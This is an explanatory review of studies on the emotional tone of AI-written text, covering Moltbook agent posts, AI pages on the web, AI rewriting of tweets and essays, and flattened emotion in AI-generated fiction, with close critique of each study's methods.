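Researchers wrote the prompts in all of these studies. Moltbook, a copy of Reddit for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what models write with less direction. The agents are language models that act with little supervision. A person sets up each agent and may give it a personality, and the agent then reads, posts and comments on a schedule.

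*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared 73,899 Moltbook posts and comments with 189,838 from Reddit over the same two weeks. It used five communities that exist on both sites, devoted to consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and getting things off one's chest. The table shows the share of words that LIWC counts as positive or negative emotion.

| | Positive, AI agents | Positive, people | Negative, AI agents | Negative, people |
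|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3.2% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Comments | 4.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The agents used fewer positive and fewer negative words than people did, and Goyal and colleagues call their language emotionally flattened. Whether it is also more positive depends on how positivity is calculated. The agents' posts have about three positive words for every negative one, while people's have fewer than two. But subtracting the share of negative words from the share of positive words gives 2.2 percentage points for the agents and 1.7 for people, a small difference.

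Positive words were 19 to 31% rarer on Moltbook, but this may not mean much by itself, because function words as a group, such as "of" and "and", were also 26 to 32% rarer. Moltbook posts may contain more lists, code or jargon, which would make every other category of word rarer too. That effect is far too small to explain why negative words were 55 to 64% rarer and words for anger more than 75% rarer. The agents therefore differ from people most clearly in how little negative emotion they express.

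Other studies of Moltbook found less anger too, but their other results differ. *MoltNet* (2026) used a language model to rate the emotion in each post and comment. Reddit had a larger share of neutral text, while Moltbook had more joy and trust and less anger. Chakraborty and colleagues also found Moltbook even more positive than their GPT-5.2 comments. Punctuation might explain part of the disagreement. Goyal and colleagues found that exclamation marks were more than three times as common in the agents' comments as in people's. A language model or VADER can register these as enthusiasm, whereas LIWC's emotion categories count only words.

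Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used a trained classifier to score almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts. It labelled 79.8% neutral, 12.2% positive and 8.0% negative. Comments were less often neutral (53.8%) and more often positive (26.6%). These figures show that AI text is not always positive, but they can't show that the agents are more neutral than people, because the study did not score any human posts.

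Posts on Moltbook are also an imperfect sample of AI writing. Nobody outside the site knows which models most of the agents run on, and some agents probably post what their owners tell them to. The most active 1% of agents wrote nearly half of the text that Goyal and colleagues collected, but the differences from Reddit remained when the researchers capped each agent's contribution.

### AI text on the web

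Most people who read AI text without asking for it probably find it on ordinary web pages. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. The share varies widely by type of page.

| Kind of page | Share containing AI text, August 2026 |
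|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| On the least connected sites | 27.5% |
| On the most connected sites | 11.6% |

A site counts as well connected here if many other well-connected sites link to it. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since late 2021 came from sites in the two least connected groups. These groups make up 99% of all sites and include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a pizza restaurant.

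The largest study of tone on the web is *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). It covers newly archived pages in English from August 2022 to May 2025, in 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive. Dolezal and colleagues aimed for 10,000 addresses a month and took no more than one from any website. They kept the longest paragraph of each page, dropped pages where it had fewer than 100 words, and used a commercial detector, Pangram v3, to decide whether AI had written or helped to write the text. By the middle of 2025 the answer was yes for about 35% of new sites. (This is higher than 24% partly because it leaves out older pages and other languages.)

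A classifier labeled each page positive, neutral or negative. AI pages had an average positive score of 0.704, slightly more than double the 0.340 for other pages. Months with a larger share of AI-written new pages also tended to have a larger share of positive pages overall (correlation 0.56, p = 0.0003).

The scores of 0.704 and 0.340 are either the share of pages labelled positive or the average probability that the classifier gave to that label, and the paper does not make clear which. Unlike VADER or labMT averages, which measure valence, neither shows how strongly positive the pages are. A web full of mildly pleasant pages could score as high as one full of ecstatic pages.

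The classifier was built for tweets and read only the first 500 characters of each text, roughly 80 words. The opening of a page may well be its most welcoming part, and a model's introduction may be warmer than what follows. Somewhat reassuringly, Ben chaabane and colleagues found that a classifier from the same family agreed with human judgements on 84% of 300 Moltbook texts, while three alternatives agreed on between 39% and 62%. But nobody in either study checked the classifier against human judgements of web pages, and an error that affected promotional writing more than other writing would distort the comparison.

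Random mistakes by the detector would shrink the measured gap, but other mistakes could widen it. The later web study found that an open version of Pangram wrongly flagged more .com pages than a rival detector did, though fewer .gov and .edu pages. If Pangram v3 has the same weakness, it may have counted some cheerful commercial pages written by people as AI text.

The most serious problem is that Dolezal and colleagues did not match AI pages with human pages of the same genre. AI text is most common on small sites like the dog-walking service's, which are likely to be cheerful whoever writes them.

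However, genre could explain the whole gap only if AI pages and other pages differed greatly in genre. Suppose that 80% of promotional pages and 20% of all other pages were positive, regardless of who wrote them. Then 84% of AI pages would have to be promotional to reach 0.704, and 23% of the rest to reach 0.340. AI text is about twice as common on .com sites as on .org sites, which suggests a much smaller difference in genre. This argument is rough because domain endings are a crude guide to genre, but it suggests that genre explains only part of the gap.

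The monthly correlation could in principle help show whether AI makes pages more positive. If small businesses had always written cheerful pages and then switched to AI, the AI pages would look unusually positive, but the web as a whole would be no more cheerful than before. Overall positivity should have risen if AI itself made pages more cheerful. If the two scores are shares of pages and human pages stayed the same, an increase in AI text from zero to 35% would raise the overall share of positive pages from 0.34 to about 0.47.

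A correlation between two monthly series is weak evidence of this. The amount of AI text rose through almost the whole period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025. For example, the archive might have collected more shop pages each year. Researchers usually address this by removing the trends, or by testing whether months with an unusually large increase in AI text also had an unusually large increase in positive pages. Dolezal and colleagues describe only the plain correlation. The result is also probably less certain than their p-value implies, because the p-value treats the months as independent, although neighbouring months tend to resemble each other.

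They also asked 303 US adults whether they agreed that, as AI content becomes more common, "online writing feels increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful". Seventy-two per cent agreed at least somewhat, 15% were neutral and 13% disagreed. The result shows that the complaint is familiar, but it is poor evidence about tone. A text can be sanitized without being cheerful, so the statement combines two complaints, and it presents AI as the cause. Most respondents also agreed with each of the survey's other five criticisms of AI text, although Dolezal and colleagues found no significant support for four of them in the web pages. Across all six, people who seldom used AI were more likely to agree than regular users.

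### Differences between genres and models

The kind of text affects how positive it is at least as much as whether AI wrote it. Classifiers of the same family rated 12% of posts by Moltbook agents as positive and gave AI-written web pages an average positive score of 0.704. A single "AI tone" is unlikely to explain both results.

Models seem to differ most from people where people complain, argue or joke darkly. On Moltbook, the community for getting things off one's chest was among those least like its Reddit counterpart, mainly because the agents used little emotional and first-person language. The philosophy and consciousness communities, where people also write abstractly, were closer to their Reddit counterparts. The students' bleak jokes and the Bangladeshi party supporter's accusations fit the same pattern. Where people are already polite, as in TopicalChat, a model has less room to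 be more positive. In medicine, ChatGPT's answers scored lower than people's on both of the programs Ha and O'Donoghue used.

Differences between models can be as large as the difference between models and people. Gemma 2 scored close to the human average on a task where GPT-4o-mini scored nearly twice as high. Models from the same developer can also differ. OpenAI made both GPT-4o-mini and o3, the model that came closest to people in the simulated chats. The gap persists in some newer models, as GPT-5.2's Reddit comments show. Reasoning models were less positive than others in the one study that compared them, but only two of its eight models were reasoning models, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

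Almost all of these results are for English. Dolezal and colleagues discarded pages in other languages, and *The truth is no diaper* included a Slovenian model but tested word associations, not prose. Since 17% of pages with no English on them now contain AI text, researchers could use plenty of existing material to test whether the same gap exists in other languages.

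## What happens to emotion when AI rewrites a person's text?

Many people write a draft and then ask a model to polish it. In the best-known study of this kind of rewriting, a model made both angry and enthusiastic posts milder, especially the angry ones. The results of studies of essays are less clear.

### Climate tweets

*When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (Maddox, 2026) describes a study that Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They asked a language model to paraphrase 50,000 tweets about climate change within Twitter's character limit. The tweets were from 2019 to 2021, before AI writing assistants were common. Strongly positive tweets became less positive and strongly negative tweets became less negative. The negative tweets changed more, and the average sentiment score rose slightly.

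Warwick Business School, where the research was done, reports that an earlier version of the study used GPT-4 to rewrite the tweets and VADER to score their sentiment. Eshghi says in the report that rewriting made the most positive and most negative tweets less extreme and also reduced the variation in sentiment across the tweets.

The effect persisted when the researchers told the model to preserve the sentiment or to concentrate on grammar, and when they switched to a more advanced model. They also found it in thousands of Amazon product reviews, where both positive and negative sentiment weakened.

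Correcting grammar can easily change a text's VADER sentiment score, even when every word stays the same. "This policy is GREAT!!!" scores 0.77, while "This policy is great." scores 0.62. People use capitals and exclamation marks to show strong feeling, so the lower score reflects a real loss, though many human copy-editors would make the same changes.

Some of the movement would occur with any paraphraser. A short tweet's VADER score depends on very few words, and an extreme score is often due to one strongly rated word. A paraphrase may replace that word, so even a faithful version will tend to score closer to the average (regression to the mean). But chance changes of wording also give some mild tweets more extreme scores, so chance alone would leave the overall spread about the same. The spread fell, which suggests that the model softened the tweets, or at least chose words less likely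 to be in VADER's lexicon.

Wang and colleagues compared the paraphrases with the original tweets, not with rewrites by human editors, so it is harder to say how much of the softening is specific to AI.

### A mildly positive set point

Warwick Business School describes the change both as a shift towards neutrality and as a shift towards positivity. The two descriptions seem to conflict, but a single rule can produce both. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model changes the valence of every text like this:

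new score = 0.1 + 0.6 × old score

| Original score | Rewritten score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | −0.44 | +0.46 |
| −0.60 | −0.26 | +0.34 |
| 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | −0.22 |

Multiplying by 0.6 shrinks the differences between texts, which makes the collection flatter. Adding 0.1 raises every score. The two effects cancel out at 0.25, the set point, so texts below 0.25 become more positive and texts above it become less positive. A text at −0.6 moves further than one at +0.6 because it starts further from 0.25. If the model repeatedly rewrote its own output by the same rule, every score would approach 0.25.

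Whether the average rises or falls depends on where it started. Negative tweets averaging −0.1 would rise to 0.04, while positive reviews averaging 0.6 would fall to 0.46.

The tweet results broadly fit this rule, but they don't show that the real set point is above zero. Flattening alone raises a negative average, as it did with the bakery. If each new score is 0.6 times the old one, an average of −0.1 becomes −0.06. Flattening would also move the negative tweets further than the positive ones if the negative tweets were more strongly worded to begin with. A small rise in the average therefore shows only that the set point is higher than the tweets' original average. To locate the set point, researchers would have to find the original score at which tweets, on average, don't change.

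### Essays and arguments

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had language models improve student essays and very short arguments, then compared the results with the originals on 57 measures, including polarity, a valence score from −1 to +1. With Llama 3.1, average polarity fell from 0.132 to 0.114. The rule in the illustration above would have raised it to 0.179, so a set point of 0.25 is too high for these texts. If the rule's factor of 0.6 were right, the set point would have to be about 0.09.

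About 46% of the arguments became more negative by over a fifth of their original score, 27% became more positive by over a fifth, and the rest changed less. The median change was −15%, but the mean was +629%. Huber and Niklaus take this gap to mean that positive changes were rare but large, but it more likely arises because percentage changes become enormous when the original score is close to zero. For example, an argument that goes from 0.001 to 0.05 has gained 4,900%, though few readers would notice the difference. The average scores before and after rewriting are a better guide, and they show a slight move towards neutral.

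The short German arguments became much more positive. They started slightly negative, so if rewriting pulls sentiment towards a score just above zero, that could explain why they rose while the English ones fell. But Huber and Niklaus scored the German texts differently, with separate probabilities for positive, neutral and negative, so the difference may come from the scoring method.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares AI edits with human ones, which the tweet study did not do. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and revised without AI after receiving expert comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then counted the emotional words in every version.

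The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each category of emotional word by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, positive words became 37 to 54% more common and negative words 24 to 38% more common. In the tweets, by contrast, both kinds of feeling weakened.

Part of the increase may come from the models cutting pronouns by 40 to 60% and determiners (words such as "the" and "this") by 25 to 50%. Suppose a 1,000-word essay contains 60 positive words, and an editor cuts only 200 function words. The share of positive words rises from 6% to 7.5%, although the editor added no positive words. But such cuts would raise the shares of positive and negative words by the same proportion, and the positive share rose more. The models also used far more adjectives, which may account for some of the rest.

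Word counts also don't measure intensity. If an editor replaces "I hate this idea" with "this idea presents significant risks and disadvantages", the sentence has more negative words and less anger. AI editing could therefore add emotional words to essays while making their tone milder.

Huber and Niklaus used essays from the same collection and found that polarity fell, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that positive words increased more than negative ones. The models, instructions and measures all differed, so both results could be true in their own settings. Together they make it unlikely that all AI rewriting moves text toward the same emotional level. The tweet study is good evidence that a model softens short, emotional posts, but not that it softens an essay that was already fairly calm.

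### Can a change of tone change the argument?

Huber and Niklaus warn that a model with a positivity bias might turn an argument against something into an argument for it. They did not measure how often this happened. They manually compared ten texts from each collection with their rewrites and noticed no significant changes in content, but this sample is too small to rule out an occasional reversal.

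Abdulhai and colleagues give an example of an edit that reversed a student's claim. The student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models often changed students' conclusions even when told to make minimal edits, but they give examples of these reversals without counting them.

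They did count stances in a separate experiment, in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without AI and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Of those 55, 27 relied on it heavily, which meant having it write at least roughly 40% of the text. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. (This is a relative increase, not a rise of 68.9 percentage points.)

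The researchers randomly chose who could use the model, but people chose how much to use it. Those with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write the essay. Comparing everyone with access to everyone without it would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the effect, since 12 of the 55 refused to have the model write any of their essay.

Neither study shows that a change of tone causes a change of stance. An essay can argue both sides in passionate language, or firmly oppose something in flat language. A model that swaps "cons" and "benefits" makes an error of meaning that would alter the argument even if the tone stayed the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to have readers judge which side each version takes, then check whether the essays whose tone changed most were also the ones that switched sides.

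### Writing styles become more alike

AI rewriting also makes people's styles more similar. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025). *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. Their main measure was the variance of writing complexity, a feature of style that could become more uniform without any loss of emotion in the texts.

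In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. The reported variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50%, which means the standard deviation fell by roughly 11 to 29%. Among the main results, variance rose only when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts. It went from 0.0090 to 0.0111, an increase that was not statistically significant.

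Variance also fell in stories, abstracts and local news after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but the decline became steeper. Increases in the share of AI text predicted later falls in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news.

The rewrites mostly kept the meaning of the originals. Sourati and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95, where 1 is identical. But a high score does not guarantee that the rewrite keeps the emotion. One of their sample passages describes someone strapped to a chair and struggling to get free. A version in academic style, which includes the phrase "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained", gives much the same facts but no longer conveys fear.

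They also trained classifiers to predict an author's traits from the original texts, then tested them on the rewrites. The F1 score fell by about six percentage points on average, and for age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. The classifiers also tended to rate authors as less empathetic after a rewrite, on every measure of empathy except personal distress.

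Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that negative-emotion words were still associated with neuroticism after rewriting, so some emotional clues survived. The rewriting could still have softened the language. If every author's writing became milder in the same proportion, the most negative authors would still be the most negative, and the correlation would be unchanged.

### Detecting AI text by rewriting it

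If rewriting moves a text towards a model's usual tone, it should change the tone of AI-written text less than that of human-written text. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, use a similar idea to detect AI writing. A language model rewrites the suspect text several times in an unemotional tone. Their method then scores the sentiment of the original and each rewrite on several dimensions and measures how much they differ. A small difference suggests that AI wrote the original.

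Tests of the method covered news, student essays, academic papers, online comments and computer code, with AI text from models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 3. The method raised F1 by up to 49.89% over other detectors, though the typical improvement is smaller.

The detector's success supports the claim that AI text is closer than human text to the tone a model produces when asked to be neutral. But the detector could also work for the simpler reason that a model changes less of everything when it rewrites AI text, because the wording is already close to its own. Some older detectors look for small changes after rewriting without measuring sentiment. The inclusion of computer code also suggests that the sentiment scores may measure something besides feeling, since most code has little feeling to remove.

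A detector of this kind should struggle with text that is unusual for its author. A person's calm account of a bus timetable may look like AI writing because it has almost no emotion to lose when rewritten, and a furious letter written by a model may look human because it has a lot.

### Who loses information?

Companies, political scientists and public health researchers track the public's mood by scoring the sentiment of large numbers of posts. If AI softens those posts, the scores will understate how strongly people feel. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating an earlier study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected sentiment in climate tweets, once with the original tweets and once with AI paraphrases. Maddox reports that several relationships kept their direction but changed in strength, and that the statistical importance of some factors shifted.

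Uneven use of AI could be more misleading than universal use. Under the illustrative rule, if everyone polished their posts, a gap of 0.20 between two groups would shrink to 0.12, but the groups would stay in the same order. Suppose instead that public mood holds steady at −0.20 while the share of people who polish their posts rises from none to half. The polished posts average −0.02, so the overall average rises to −0.11, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that public mood had improved.

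ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* describes two remedies that Wang and colleagues developed. One is to fine-tune the model so that its rewrites preserve more of the original sentiment, which helps only if the companies that run writing assistants adopt it. The other, which analysts can do themselves, is to train a second model to predict the original text's sentiment score from the rewrite. In tests, the second model recovered much of the lost sentiment.

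Under the illustrative rule, predicting a post's original score would mean running the formula backwards, which turns −0.26 back into −0.60. The analyst has to know which posts AI rewrote, because applying the correction to an untouched post at −0.60 would give −1.17, which is below the scale's minimum. The correction also magnifies random errors in the scores by two-thirds, so it is more reliable for the average of thousands of posts than for any one of them.

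The recipient of a single message cannot make this correction. Suppose an annoyed customer writes a complaint that scores −0.6 and a furious customer writes one that scores −0.9. After polishing, the complaints score −0.26 and −0.44. The furious customer still sounds angrier, but ordinary differences in wording could now hide the gap, and a manager might reasonably decide that neither complaint is urgent. This loss is separate from any effect on how much the manager trusts or likes the sender.

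Senders may not try to stop AI from changing the emotion in their text. In the experiment on money and happiness, heavy AI users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the results as people who had worked alone. Some senders welcome a softer tone. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* describes a field experiment from October 2022 in which an AI assistant suggested more polite or more understanding versions of people's messages during political conversations. The 1,574 participants accepted 1,798 of its 2,742 suggestions. A courteous message in those conversations could have come from a calm sender or from an angry one who had accepted a suggestion.

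## Are stories written by AI emotionally flatter?

AI stories tend to have tidier plots and more predictable endings than professional literary fiction. In the most detailed study, they also had less anger and surprise, but sadness, fear and warmth were close to the human level, so the study did not find a general loss of feeling. The differences are smaller when AI stories are compared with amateur fiction.

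### Film plots by GPT-4

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 819 recent, lesser-known films with summaries by GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. GPT-4 received each film's genre and a reworded title and opening, and invented the rest. Sixteen people with a background in English or story analysis then sorted 440 of the summaries by story arc, meaning how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

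More than half of GPT-4's plots followed the same arc, in which a character starts well, gets into trouble and gets out again. This arc was also the most common in the human-written films, but GPT-4 used it more often. Two arcs that end badly, a steady fall and a fall-rise-fall, together made up 24% of the human plots and 3% of GPT-4's. A steady rise from misery to success made up 4% of the human plots and 13% of GPT-4's.

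The annotators also marked five turning points in each plot. The first three, which set up the story and its goal, came at about the same place in both groups. The major setback and the climax came earlier in GPT-4's plots, and Tian and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often introduced them briefly and resolved them quickly.

The researchers had GPT-4 choose three adjectives for the main character's emotions in each sentence, then looked up each adjective's valence (how positive it is) and arousal (how intense it is) in a lexicon. Emotions in GPT-4's plots were more positive and less intense than in human plots, and both gaps widened from the midpoint onwards. But these scores reflect the characters' emotions as GPT-4 interpreted them. A summary leaves out most of the prose through which a story conveys feeling, so the result can't show whether full-length AI stories read as flat.

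### Tidy plots and stated morals

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) studied full stories by newer models. A model turned each of 10,272 published short stories into a writing prompt, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote a story from every prompt. Another model compared a sample of the results and proposed 304 features that might distinguish them, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. Gemini 3 Flash recorded these features for all 61,608 stories, and its answers agreed well with people's on a sample of 240 (kappa = 0.84).

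| Feature of the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choices settle the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The plot ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The main character's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| The text mainly names emotions outright | 29% | 8% |

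A classifier that saw only features of the narrative, and none of style, could tell human from AI stories with an F1 of 0.93.

A story with one plot line and a stated moral can still be harrowing, so tidiness doesn't show that a story is emotionally flat. The prompts may also have caused some of the tidiness. They were short and kept the direction of the original story's theme, so they gave the models the theme but probably not the subplots. The human stories were longer too, averaging about 6,400 words in the test set against 4,500 for the AI stories, which left more room for subplots.

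The differences in the last two rows of the table matter for measuring emotion. Russell and colleagues explain that a person might write that a character "felt afraid", while a model describes a tightening chest and cold sweat. A measure based on a word list will count "afraid" as negative but may not count the physical description. AI stories could therefore score as more neutral than they seem to a reader.

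Among the models, events escalated least in Claude's stories, which tended to end quietly. Gemini's stories had the tidiest endings, but 88% of them had a bleak and oppressive setting, so a tidy ending doesn't always make a story upbeat.

### One model at four stages of training

The most detailed evidence on flatness comes from the story-continuation study by Li and colleagues. They used 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 writing-workshop stories from the Tell Me a Story collection, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story short and had four versions of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, write the rest. These were the base model and the versions produced by three successive stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program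 can check.

An emotion classifier gave one label to each sentence in continuations of *New Yorker* stories. The table shows the percentage of sentences with each kind of label.

| Feeling | Human | Base model | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
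| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Conflict fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning, and surprise fell mostly during preference tuning. Reinforcement learning changed little. The design shows at which stage each fell, but not which training data or rewards caused the declines.

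"Conflict" here means anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust in a sentence, not conflict in the plot. If two sisters who both want their mother's house discuss it politely, the classifier might not label any line as conflict.

The finished model wrote far fewer angry and surprised sentences than the human authors, but slightly more sad and fearful ones. It also wrote slightly fewer warm sentences, so there is no sign that it added cheer. The average valence of its continuations could still be higher, because neutral sentences replaced angry ones. The flat version of the bakery's bad days raised the average in the same way.

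The base model's 46.7% figure deserves less weight than the others. The model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors and 15 for the finished model, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain something angry. In the workshop and StoryStar stories, where the base model wrote shorter sentences, conflict was about as common as in the human text (12% for the base model and 11% for humans in the workshop stories, and 10% for both in the StoryStar stories). Only the *New Yorker* stories, one of the three sources, therefore support the claim that a base model overdoes anger and that post-training then overcorrects.

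The base model also received only the story, while the other versions received an instruction to continue it in the same style. When Li and colleagues added the instruction to the base model's input, the combined share of conflict and surprise for *New Yorker* stories fell from 79% to 69%. The finished model's share was 21%, so the instruction explains only a small part of the difference between the two models.

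The comparison between the human authors and the finished model is sounder because their sentences were of similar length, but it relies on Li and colleagues' assumption that the classifier makes similar mistakes in human and AI text. They tested the classifier on sentences from other literary prose, not on the models' continuations. If OLMo's continuations show emotion through the body as often as the AI stories in *StoryScope* did, the classifier may have missed more emotion in them than in the human text, in which case some of the extra neutral sentences would be errors.

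### Uneven movement between topics

Li and colleagues also measured how evenly a story moves from one topic to the next. They converted each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning and measured the distance from each sentence to the one after it. They then calculated

unevenness = standard deviation of the distances / average distance

A story scores high if it spends five sentences in a kitchen and then jumps ten years ahead, and low if it moves on by a similar amount in every sentence.

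In the human continuations of *New Yorker* stories, the average step distance was 1.133 and the standard deviation was 0.117. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives an unevenness of about 0.10. The finished model had an average of 1.167 and a standard deviation of 0.095, for an unevenness of about 0.08. The model's steps varied less in length, but they were slightly longer on average, so it was not simply sticking more closely to the topic.

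Much of the unevenness in the human stories came from the order of their sentences. Shuffling the sentences lowered the human stories' score by 0.023 and the finished model's by only 0.005, which removed about four-fifths of the gap between them.

One pair of continuations illustrates the score. Friends are drinking in a pub before an election. The human author has them sing, mentions that they are all taking cabs home, and then goes straight to "Election day is finally here, my friends". The model keeps the characters in the pub, where they plan a street dance. Both passages are easy to follow, but only the human author's jumps abruptly. However, the score measures rhythm, and a story could move at an even pace even if all its characters were furious.

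### Flatter than which human stories?

The size of the emotional gap depends heavily on the human stories. The table compares the human continuations with the finished model's, again as percentages of sentences.

| Source | Conflict and surprise, human | Conflict and surprise, AI | Neutral, human | Neutral, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 41.0 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 45.1 |
| Workshops | 26.5 | 19.5 | 36.2 | 40.2 |
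| StoryStar | 23.2 | 17.3 | 38.6 | 38.8 |

How emotionally flat OLMo's stories seem depends on which human stories they are compared with. They had half as many intense sentences as stories in *The New Yorker*. The gap was smaller with StoryStar, where OLMo's stories had modestly fewer intense sentences and a similar share of neutral ones.

OLMo's own stories hardly differed between sources. The share of conflict and surprise varied by 17.8 percentage points between sources in the human stories, but by only 3.3 in OLMo's. The variation in unevenness was 62% smaller than in the human stories, and the differences in writing style almost vanished. OLMo was instructed to keep each story's tone, style and narrative voice, but it wrote much the same way whether it was continuing a professional's story or an amateur's.

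Li and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls all fiction towards one way of writing, and that professional fiction loses the most because it starts furthest from it. But *The New Yorker* is one magazine with its own taste, and the study includes no novels, genre magazines or fiction in other languages.

### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Li and colleagues repeated the test with the base model and finished assistant from each of three families: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The assistant wrote fewer conflict and surprise sentences than its base model in all nine combinations of family and source. With *New Yorker* stories, the share of these sentences fell from 68% to 39% for Qwen, from 68% to 35% for Llama and from 55% to 33% for Gemma. This is good evidence that post-training reduces emotional intensity in more than one family.

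It does not show that these assistants write flatter stories than people do. The next table sets the assistants' percentages of conflict and surprise beside the human ones. (The human figures for *The New Yorker* vary because each family continued a different set of stories.)

| Assistant | *New Yorker*, human | *New Yorker*, AI | Workshops, human | Workshops, AI | StoryStar, human | StoryStar, AI |
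|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 41.0 | 38.9 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 25.4 | 55.9 | 22.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 25.4 | 27.9 | 22.6 | 24.9 |

With *New Yorker* stories, all three assistants came within about two points of the human authors. With the other stories, all three wrote more conflict and surprise than people did, and Llama wrote more than twice as much. Of the four families, only OLMo's assistant ended up far below the human level.

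The result for topics was more consistent. In all three sources, all three assistants moved between topics more evenly than the human authors did. This suggests that even movement between topics is a more general feature of AI fiction than muted emotion.

### Is this just good editing?

Li and colleagues raise the objection that an editor might see nothing wrong with these results, and they give two replies. Editors cut melodrama, smooth out erratic jumps and keep a writer's style consistent. If the base model's stories were overwrought, post-training may simply have made the same kinds of changes.

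The first reply is that post-training went too far. An editor correcting an overwrought story would stop at around the level of good human fiction, but OLMo passed that level and became more neutral. Li and colleagues also say that the finished model ended up further from human writing than the base model had been. In percentage points, their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only narrowly. For conflict, the base model was 27 points above the human level and the finished model was 12 points below it. The claim that post-training went too far still holds for OLMo, but it doesn't apply to Qwen, Llama or Gemma, whose assistants ended up near the human level or above it.

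Their second reply is that stories in *The New Yorker* are professionally edited, yet the finished model differs from them more than from the other two sources. This is partly persuasive, because heavily edited fiction can evidently keep its anger and surprise. But the published stories don't show what the editors changed. The drafts may have been even more intense, and the magazine also chooses which stories to print. A direct test would give the base model's continuations to human editors and measure their changes.

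Neither reply shows that the flatter stories are worse. Li and colleagues did not ask any readers about the stories and make no claim about quality. Readers might not notice the missing anger, or might prefer the calmer version.

### Happy endings and unresolved conflict

The evidence that GPT-4 tends to write happy endings dates from 2023, and there is less direct evidence on newer models. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, from prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential American story". In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small home town, where people have lost touch with their history or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives and she decides to stay.

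The stories for other countries mostly followed the same plot in a different setting. In the Norwegian stories, for example, heroines met spirits in the forest before they organised the village. Rettberg and Wigers found that the model's stories played down tension, almost never included romance, and sanitised real conflicts. Characters in the Palestinian stories clearly lived with conflict, but they responded to it by standing firm with their community.

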